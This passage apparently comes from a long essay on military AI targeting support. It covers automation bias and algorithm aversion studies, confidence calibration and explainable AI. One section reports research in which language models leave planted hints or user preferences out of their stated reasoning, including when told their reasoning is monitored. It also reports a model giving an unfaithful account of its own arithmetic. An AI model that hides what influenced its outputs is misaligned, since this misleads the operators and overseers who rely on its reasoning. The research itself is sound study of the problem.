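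The 45 percent therefore results mostly from the experiment's design. The AI was right in about half the rounds, and most people kept their answers, so any group that tended to do so would score a little under 50 percent. The similarity between cadets and civilians is almost no evidence about whether military training reduces aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

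The same counts allow a rough comparison of good and bad changes of mind. If the AI was right in 796 of the civilians' rounds and they kept their answer in 718 of those, they changed to the right answer about 78 times. They changed to the wrong answer 143 times, so the advice seems to have done them more harm than good, even if the AI happened to be right in a few dozen more or fewer rounds. The cadets changed to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one 20 times, but these numbers are too small to show that the advice helped them.

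Even the 18 percent figure for civilians probably understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice matched it, there was no change of answer to count. If two-thirds of first answers were right, then wrong advice contradicted the civilians in only two-thirds of the rounds where it was given, and they switched in about 27 percent of those. The figure also leaves out the harm done when wrong advice confirms a mistake. A person who doubts a wrong answer may stop doubting it when a machine's advice confirms it, as the Patriot operators near Karbala grew more confident when their screens matched.

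### Approving a strike and pulling a trigger

The Israeli study *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic task. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) posted in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

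In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a decision-support system, but the gap disappeared when they saw more detailed information. He adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

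The researchers designed the comparison to test the common worry that people defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* gives this as the research question for what appears to be the same project. The results suggest that Israeli personnel don't defer more to AI, at least when they judge a strike in an experiment. The experiment had 2,015 participants, so it is much stronger evidence about soldiers than the survey of 236 cadets.

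However, approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them is algorithm aversion only if the machine deserves as much trust as the officers. If it makes more mistakes than they do, or if nobody has shown how many it makes, caution is the right response. The comparison also can't show whether people trusted both sources too much. If, to use invented figures, participants approved 80 percent of strikes recommended by officers and 70 percent of those recommended by AI, when only half of each were justified, they would favor the officers' recommendations and still approve far too many strikes from both sources.

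For the same reason, closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. More detail might have helped participants judge each strike on its merits, as the abstract's reference to "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests. Or it might have made the machine's recommendations seem better supported without helping participants tell good ones from bad. To tell which happened, researchers would have to plant errors in the recommendations and count how many of them participants caught.

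In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues planted errors in a simulation with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees were told they were operating a remote-controlled gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse.

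In half of the 24 possible clips, a person in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the rest, a man or woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had on-screen labels like those of real object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Other clips had no labels. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the law of war and the trainees' orders, which were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

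The labels, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it, and that neither group considers that it might have no effect.

The researchers could have missed a small effect, though. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, or 324 each with right labels, wrong labels and no labels if they were split evenly. With about 80 percent of decisions correct, chance alone could produce a difference of around 6 percentage points between any two of these groups. Wrong labels could therefore have caused a mistake in one decision in 25 without the researchers detecting it.

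The labels also added little useful information. They named objects, such as a rifle, but the trainees' orders depended on intent. The briefing had warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label didn't settle whether to fire. And the trainees could check each label against the video of the person. This result may apply to soldiers who look through a camera, but it is much weaker evidence about an operator who sees only a symbol.

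### Wrong answers from a chatbot

People can be far more deferential when they have to work out an answer and would rather not. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. Participants could ask an AI assistant for help, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some of the puzzles wrongly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions.

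In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people with an assistant did about 25 percentage points better than those without one when the assistant was right, and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Those who asked it for help followed its wrong answers roughly four times in five. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right. People did better under these conditions, but the assistant's wrong answers still worsened their results.

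These people were solving puzzles at home with little at stake, so the rate of four in five shouldn't be applied to officers choosing targets. Still, the comparison with the aircraft tests shows that an experiment's result depends heavily on its design. People in the aircraft tests had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which gave them something to defend, whereas people in the puzzle experiments could ask the machine before they had thought about the question. The analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo was in a similar position to the puzzle solvers.

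### Supporting a system without trusting it

Other studies survey attitudes. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Many future American generals and admirals come from these schools. Each officer read a short scenario about a military AI system and rated their trust in it and support for it from 1 to 5 (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*).

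The scenarios differed in whether the AI helped with battlefield decisions or the strategy of a whole war, and in whether a human or a machine supervised it. One group read a scenario that specified neither. Compared with that group, officers' trust in machine-supervised strategic AI was 18.8 percent lower, and their support for it was 18.3 percent lower. When a human supervised the strategic AI, trust was only 10.5 percent lower.

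Of the four types, officers supported battlefield AI under machine supervision the most, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which senior leaders regard as essential for defeating a major power. He thinks officers may feel obliged to accept ways of fighting that go against their own preferences. Officers who worried about falling behind other countries tended to trust AI more, while those with more education trusted it less.

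The sample wasn't representative of the American military, and giving a rating on a five-point scale is very different from making a decision in combat. But the result gives reason to doubt the common assumption that a commander who supports buying a targeting system also trusts it. Similarly, a survey that finds officers sceptical of AI doesn't show that they will question its recommendations once they have been told to use it.

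In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) also asked officers at the same two colleges what would make them trust AI that advises on strategy. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that vary in several features at once, to estimate how much each feature matters. Officers trusted such AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left humans some control. International regulation also increased their trust. They also considered the protection of civilians and their own soldiers, and the success of the mission.

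He argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. The survey does show that officers have sensible criteria when they have time to think about them. But he defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and the officers weren't making that decision under pressure. An officer could want precision and human control in a system and still accept the output of one that lacks them, if it is the only system available and the list is long.

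Too little trust also has drawbacks. *Trust but verify*, Brookings' account of surveying senior officers at the same colleges, gives the example that distrust could lengthen target approval and leave a military with the weakness the technology was meant to fix. A longer approval process would be a serious problem in missile defence, but it might have been an advantage when the target was a fixed site such as the school in Minab.

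### Why people seem more deferential in war

Some of the disagreement between experiments and field accounts may come from the field accounts. Fortune (2024) reported the Israeli officers' claim that they spent only seconds on each name Lavender produced, but said it couldn't verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting in The Washington Post, they think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an officer who approved a doubtful target may have been following policy rather than showing automation bias.

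Evidence from accidents and leaks also overrepresents deference to machines, because nobody has a reason to hold an inquiry or call a journalist when an officer rejects a good recommendation. Algorithm aversion could be common in war even if outsiders hardly ever see it. This is a good reason to take the Israeli experiments seriously, even though they seem to conflict with the best-known accounts of Israeli targeting.

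But the experiments also leave out most of what might cause deference. Refusing an imaginary strike has no consequences. Nobody escapes to attack the participant's friends, and no commander asks why the list is behind schedule. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people see harmful inaction as less blameworthy than harmful action, so refusing is also the easiest answer to defend. In a war, an officer may have to explain refusing a strike but not approving one.

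Responsibility also feels different in an experiment. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person who defers to a machine avoids some of the guilt for what happens. Participants in an experiment haven't killed anyone, so they have no guilt to avoid, but they know that researchers are watching and may want to appear careful. Higher stakes could therefore make real officers more cautious, because the deaths are real, or more deferential, because they could be blamed for them.

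Workload probably matters more. The trainees in Australia watched one clip at a time and had nothing else to do, so they had none of the competing jobs that led people to overlook failures in the 1993 gauge experiment. The time limits in the aircraft tests don't replace those jobs, because people could study the picture without interruption for 7 or 10 seconds.

Repetition could make even a careful person defer to the machine. If 90 percent of the names on a list are right, a reviewer who thoroughly checks ten of them has a 35 percent chance of finding no mistakes. After a few hundred names, checking may feel pointless, particularly if the reviewer never learns about the mistakes that got through. Participants in the aircraft tests saw ten pictures, and the advice was wrong about half the time. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate automation, the tests would tend to understate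 the problem.

An AI system that recommends many more targets can increase the number of approved strikes even if officers approve a smaller share of them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80 percent of the human-made targets and only 40 percent of the AI's, they would be strongly averse to the AI, but approved strikes would still rise from 80 to 7,300 a year. An experiment that compares approval rates for single strikes can't measure this effect, and a reporter who saw thousands of approvals might easily mistake them for a sign of blind trust.

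Someone also decides which recommendations reach the reviewer. An article on AI in military decisions (War on the Rocks, 2026) argues that a list of AI-generated targets can narrow the choices so much that other targets, or the option of not striking, never get proper consideration, and that time limits can then reduce approval to "a procedural act". Officers in a real headquarters can show deference by failing to ask for an option that isn't on the screen. Experiments don't capture this because participants get one case with clear options to accept or reject it.

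Orders could make people defer to a machine they distrust. Participants in these experiments were free to reject the machine's advice, but a military can tell its officers to treat a system's output as sound, as Lavender's users said theirs had done. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures could make people rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. The officers in Lushenko's study supported a kind of AI more than they trusted it, so some officers might follow such an order willingly. Warning them about automation bias wouldn't help much, because they would be relying on the system to follow orders rather than out of bias.

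Omission errors are the largest gap in these studies. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure them, because participants could revise their answer only after receiving advice. The Israeli study likewise compared responses to recommendations. Neither design could reproduce what reportedly happened before the strike on Minab, when some staff expected software to warn them about bad records but no warning came, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes that failure to old or incomplete intelligence combined with systems designed to turn it into decisions faster.

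Researchers could measure omission errors without waiting for another strike. They could give two groups of officers the same few hundred target records, including some outdated ones, and tell one group that software will flag problems. If the software failed to flag some of the outdated records, comparing how many of those each group caught would show how much the officers with software had stopped checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used much the same design with students in 1999. Students with the automated aid caught 59 percent of the problems it missed, compared with 97 percent for students without it, a far larger gap than any in the recent studies of cadets.

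## Whether explanations and confidence scores help operators catch errors

The students in the 1999 experiment could have caught every fault by reading the gauges. Operators of targeting systems often have no comparable instrument to check, so designers try to give them another way to judge an output. A *confidence score* is a system's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be right. *Explainable AI* covers methods that show users why a model produced an output.

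An explanation or confidence score can help operators catch errors only if it looks different when the output is wrong. If the reasons given for wrong labels are as convincing as those for right labels, they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and make the operator more confident without adding any evidence that the label is right.

### Five aids and what they draw on

An image classifier computes a number for each possible type of object, and a standard formula turns these numbers into percentages. The highest percentage usually becomes the confidence score. Outputs with low scores tend to be wrong more often, so the score can help an operator choose which outputs to examine first. But the label and the score come from the same calculation, so whatever made the label wrong may also have made the score high.

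Heatmaps highlight the pixels in an image that most affected the label. One method is to cover small parts of the image in turn and record how far the score falls. If the label is "launcher" and the heatmap highlights a shadow beside the truck, the operator has good reason to doubt the label. If it highlights the truck, the operator still doesn't know whether the truck is a launcher. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review that included 20 papers on explanations, found that heatmaps helped people follow an AI's output in complex visual tasks, but that showing several kinds of explanation at once increased mental load. Earlier work summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) suggests that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text do.

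A system can also display similar past cases, typically the training examples that the model measures as closest to the new object. An analyst can compare the new picture with five confirmed launchers, but a model that confuses water tankers with launchers will probably retrieve launchers when shown a tanker. The display would be more useful if it also showed the nearest water tankers and how many of the similar cases turned out to be mislabelled.

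Sources and dates can direct operators from a model's output to the photograph, report or database record behind it. A date, like the image date suggested earlier for Maven, takes only a second to read. A link to a source is useful only if the operator has time to open it and the mistake didn't come from the source itself.

A language model can write out reasons for its answer that are easy to read and may contain facts the operator can check, but it can argue for almost any conclusion. While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. ChatGPT produced a usable argument for both.

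Any of these aids can help modestly by showing which evidence the system has already used. If the Patriot display in Kuwait had listed "no IFF reply" among the reasons for classifying the track as a missile, the crew might have realised that the failed interrogation was not new evidence.

### When the display still reads 90 percent

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are right. Suppose a unit uses a system in the desert where its developers tested it. The system labels 1,000 objects as armoured vehicles with 90 percent confidence, and about 900 of the labels are right. The unit then moves to wooded hills, where branches cover parts of the vehicles and farm machinery stands under the trees. The display again shows 90 percent confidence for 1,000 objects, but only 720 of the labels are right. The number of wrong labels has nearly tripled, from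 about 100 to 280.

The score stays the same when accuracy drops because its calculation doesn't depend on whether the labels turn out to be correct. Training fixed the formula that turns pixels into a score, so a pattern that was a vehicle nine times out of ten in the desert produces the same score in the hills. The operator sees one object at a time and often never learns what it was. Even an operator who learned what ten objects in the hills were would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing nine or ten correct labels.

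The difference can change a decision. In the earlier example of an airliner with 150 people aboard, a crew needed to be 83 percent sure before firing. A crew that trusted a displayed 90 percent could fire when the true figure, 72 percent, was below that threshold.

A change in the base rate can make confidence scores similarly unreliable, even if the model recognises vehicles as well as before. If half the objects in the developers' test were vehicles but only a tenth of those in the new area are, vehicle labels scored at 90 percent will be right only half the time.

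To measure calibration, testers take objects whose identity they know, group them by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of labels that were right. In the hills the gap is 18 percentage points. The most common summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages these gaps and gives more weight to larger groups:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |share right − average score|

Here *n* is the number of objects in a group, *N* is the total, and Σ means adding up over all groups. Pooling the data can hide the problem. If testers combined 9,000 objects from the desert with 1,000 from the hills, all scored at 90 percent, then 8,820 of the 10,000 labels would be right, a gap of only 1.8 points. Testers would have to report the hills separately to find the 18-point gap there. This is why it makes sense that Pfaff lists calibration and performance across contexts as separate grounds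 for trusting a system.

The usual repair for overconfident scores is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw numbers by a constant before turning them into percentages. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident and that this method corrected much of the problem. With only two possible types, a score of *p* means the two raw numbers differ by ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. That difference is 2.20 for a score of 90 percent and 0.94 for 72 percent, so dividing by 2.33 turns 90 percent into 72. It also turns 99 percent into 88 and 60 percent into 54.

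Temperature scaling doesn't change any labels. All 1,000 objects now have a confidence score of 72 percent, which matches the share labeled correctly but doesn't help an operator find the 280 labeled wrongly. To catch particular errors, operators need scores that are lower for wrong labels than for right ones, and a system can be perfectly calibrated without providing them.

Developers also need labelled examples from the new terrain to choose the constant. Checking 50 objects would usually reveal the drop in accuracy, since about 45 labels should be right at the desert rate and only about 36 at the rate in the hills. But somebody has to visit the objects or get better pictures of them, and the unit may have moved again by then. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections in 2019 and found that they can fail on data that differ from the training data, so a correction worked out at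 home can fail abroad. Software can at least warn the operator that new images differ from the training images and that the score is therefore less trustworthy than usual.

### DARPA's programme and the early experiments

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a programme update by Gunning (2017), listed questions that users have about an AI system, including why it did something, when it fails and "When can I trust you?" A heatmap addresses why the system did something, but the other two questions require evidence about its past errors.

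In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha described three research challenges: making models easier to explain, designing good displays, and understanding the psychology of effective explanations. The programme assumed that explanations would make AI more useful to people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) still stated that autonomous systems' inability to explain their decisions would limit their effectiveness.

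In one early experiment, explanations made people less likely to trust a bad classifier. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten said they trusted it. After the students saw highlights showing that it relied on the snow rather than the animals, only three did. But the students were judging a whole model without time pressure, which is closer to an inspector's job than to an operator's.

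Experiments on single decisions were less encouraging. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by giving their own answer first. This reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked it less. Recent studies mostly confirm that explanations raise acceptance, and measure more precisely what happens when the advice is wrong.

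### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The responses were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and links to sources. The results show how often people's final answers were correct:

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
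|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations moved people towards Theta's answer in both cases and made them less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it added one.

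Sources were the only aid that helped people in both cases, and adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong. However, 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37 percent of the time if they opened a link and 24 percent if they didn't, though those who opened links may have been more careful anyway. The linked pages were also real, relevant and generally accurate, whereas the targeting staff in the Minab case had a less reliable database.

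A written explanation can expose an error if it contradicts itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People answered correctly 30 percent of the time when wrong explanations contained contradictions, compared with 17 percent when they were consistent. Kim and colleagues used only three contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

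Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a setup closer to a military system that combines several kinds of data. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. An AI judged each car from photographs and technical details, and was right for 75 percent of them. Some people also saw a written explanation, some saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details, and some saw both.

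The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Showing the separate verdicts also raised acceptance of correct advice, from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, but the drop in rejection of wrong advice was clearer, from 41.9 to 35.8 percent.

Participants were more willing to accept the advice when the separate verdicts agreed, but disagreement between the verdicts didn't change their behaviour. Agreement shouldn't have reassured them, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants couldn't have known this, and outside the experiment, agreement between sources is often evidence that they are right. Still, both verdicts came from the same language model and used the asking price, so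 they could easily share an error.

All four groups got between 61.8 and 66.9 percent right, less than the 75 percent they would have got by accepting everything the AI told them. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their score, so a higher score doesn't show that they have become better at spotting its mistakes.

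For every 100 recommendations in the car experiment, showing separate verdicts would lead people to accept about 3.7 more correct ones and 1.5 more wrong ones. This does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The ratio is likely to be far higher when the target is a fixed building and the strike could wait a week.

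### When explanations help

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people choosing between two options. People who had AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain came from the advice. Explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone, based on 7,706 participants. In the car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, that would be about one percentage point.

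Even this estimate may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with the lowest, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag found no significant difference between highlighting important features, showing similar examples and giving *counterfactuals*, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different output.

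A small average effect can hide studies with opposite results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Some clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained wrong advice, which is the effect an explanation should have when the advice is wrong.

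One positive result comes from Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*. They asked 4,302 members of the public to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and those who received explanations with the AI's predictions did better. One possible reason is that they could check the explanation against the report, which an air-defence operator who sees only a symbol can't do.

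Learning from mistakes may matter more than the form of the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people had explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the right answer after each case, the combination did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

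These figures compare the pair with the better partner working alone, so they don't measure the effect of adding an explanation. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues' interpretation is still sensible. To learn that highlights on snow usually accompany mistakes, a person has to find out which outputs were mistakes. The typical study gave people 30 cases, one session and no practice, which leaves little chance to learn.

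On this evidence, explanations are most likely to help when users can compare them with the original data and have learned from feedback what a bad explanation looks like. They make little difference to users who already know the answer or have no time to read. They do harm when they make a wrong output more convincing and users can't check it, especially if acting on it is irreversible. Weapon operators are often in this last situation. If operators become more willing to approve when they receive more detail, as the Israeli personnel did, that could be a sign of either help or harm.

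### Plausible reasons that don't describe the computation

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model actually computed, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations side by side, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the correct answer, 95, it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, describing the method of carrying the one that schools teach.

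In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for heatmaps in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the heatmap again. If the map depended on what the network had learned, it should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Such a method would outline a truck even if the network could not recognize trucks. Another test erases the highlighted pixels and records whether the score falls further than when random pixels are erased.

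Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explanations of object detection often get worse when the data change. A heatmap that passes tests in the laboratory may therefore fail in the field, and the operator in the wooded hills could have a less reliable heatmap and a less reliable score at the same time.

To test a language model's written reasoning, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

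Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. These scores depend partly on how the cases are classified. In his earlier work, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a model's faithfulness score means little unless the classification method is reported with it.

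His keyword search also found acknowledgements of an influence in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6 percent of the answers shown to users. An operator who sees only the answer could miss an influence recorded in the reasoning.

Where a hint appears also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

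In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded this less often when the model had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

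Gema and colleagues didn't test military systems, but targeting software gets much of its information in the less favourable way, from databases and intercepted messages. A commander's suspicion about a building could reach a model in an email thread and shape its assessment without appearing in the reasons it gives. The experiment doesn't prove that the preference caused each answer, although the researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position when the preference was absent.

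A model's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it may still reveal a good deal of bad behaviour. An operator can also check a claim without knowing whether the model relied on it, as with the populations of Brazil and South America. Faithfulness matters more to a developer or accident investigator who needs to predict the next error. Even a faithful explanation can support a terrible decision. "The database lists this building as a military facility" would have accurately described the Minab record, but the building was a school.

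### Could a look inside the model serve as a field check?

Because written reasons may leave things out, some researchers examine the model's internal numbers. One method is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict from those numbers whether an answer is right. According to Young, such work has looked for information about an answer's correctness that is missing from the written reasoning. If that information exists, a probe could flag a doubtful output even when the text is worded confidently. A probe runs quickly enough for an operator to use.

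However, a probe also learns from examples, so it can fail in new conditions for the same reason as a confidence score. In the hills, 280 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. A probe that flags 80 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of right ones leaves 704 unflagged, of which 56 (8 percent) are wrong. If the change of terrain weakens the probe so that it flags 40 percent of wrong labels and 30 percent of right ones, 168 of the 672 unflagged labels (25 percent) are wrong. That is little better than the 28 percent error rate without the probe, and an unflagged label would now look as if it had passed a check.

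Tracing a computation step by step, as Anthropic did with the sum, provides a fuller account but takes much longer. In 2025 its researchers said that understanding a trace took a person a few hours even for short prompts, and that the method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Better tools may have shortened the work since then, but the method still seems more useful to investigators and developers than to an operator with a minute to decide. A probe could help sort outputs for review if its developers had tested it where the unit was fighting.

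Neither method independently checks the facts. A probe might show that a model is classifying an unfamiliar object as a vehicle on little evidence, but it can't show that a database record is out of date or that an opponent has forged a document.

### Open the box or compare several boxes

Lindelauf, who leads the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, and Meerveld, an air force officer who coordinates it, want armed forces to understand the systems they buy. They complain that companies either don't make their methods explainable or keep them secret to protect their business. As a compromise, they propose that proprietary systems stay closed to the market but that trusted governments get the right to audit them. They also want armed forces to employ enough experts of their own to carry out the audits.

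In *Alien Oracles*, Hill, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, say they think this kind of understanding will stop being possible as AI advances (Hill and Blair, 2025). They argue that the most valuable advice from advanced AI will be the least comprehensible, and compare it to a move by the program AlphaGo in 2016 that expert Go players first took for a mistake. They also warn that a system might give commanders a comforting explanation that has little to do with its calculation, and that in wartime nobody would have time to find out. The experiments on planted hints support their concern that explanations may not reflect the calculation.

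One proposal is to compare the outputs of AI systems instead of explaining them. Several independently built systems would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed, much as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data. If the systems disagreed, a human would step in.

The plan depends on the systems making different mistakes. If companies train their models on much the same data, or connect them to the same target database, the systems will often make the same mistakes. Their agreement would be weak evidence, as with the two alarms described earlier. Three models given the Minab record would probably all have classified the school as a military site.

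Comparing systems also works poorly for the excellent but hard-to-understand plans that worry Hill and Blair. If only the best system can find such a plan, the others will disagree, and the plan will go to a human who, by Hill and Blair's own argument, can't understand it. AlphaGo's move would have had trouble passing this check. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games whether its strange moves work. Military outcomes are harder to learn from because, as Pfaff points out, a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a false pattern.

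Lindelauf and Meerveld have the stronger case when a system identifies objects, because people can compare its outputs with the world. Auditors could look for models that rely on snow or shadows and test their calibration in each kind of terrain. Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them, and Lindelauf and Meerveld don't specify what sort of explanation an operator or commander needs. The experiments suggest giving operators fewer arguments for the system's conclusion and more information they can check, such as the original image, its date and the system's recent error rate in similar conditions.

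## Relying on tests and rules when a system cannot be explained

Few commanders could explain how a radar turns echoes into tracks, and nobody expects them to. They rely on other people's tests and on rules about when to use the equipment. Some people think armed forces should treat AI the same way, and that a commander needs to know how often a system is wrong and in what conditions, but not how it works. Others reply that the law of war requires an attacker to have reasons for believing that a particular target is military, and that an output nobody can explain doesn't give the attacker such reasons.

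### Is a good test record enough?

One argument for relying on test results is that people already do so with things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Armies also use dogs to find explosives, and a handler who can't say what the dog smelled can still know how often it was right in trials.

Human judgment is opaque too, as Kovite argued in *I, Black Box* (2019). She is a lawyer in the U.S. Army Reserve and advises the American Red Cross, but she wrote in a personal capacity. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave many reasons for their choice, but none mentioned the word pair. In another, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive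 one. The experimenter sometimes handed them the wrong photograph and asked them to explain their choice. They noticed the switch only 25 percent of the time, and otherwise readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Kovite gives a military example from Kunduz, Afghanistan, where American forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in 2015 and killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person on the ground answered that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, which assumed that they were not civilians.

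Kovite hoped that explainable AI would describe its own decisions more accurately than people do. That looks optimistic, because in the experiments with planted hints, language models also left out what influenced them. But her evidence about people still supports the more modest point that anyone who demands a complete explanation from a machine is asking for something soldiers can't provide either.

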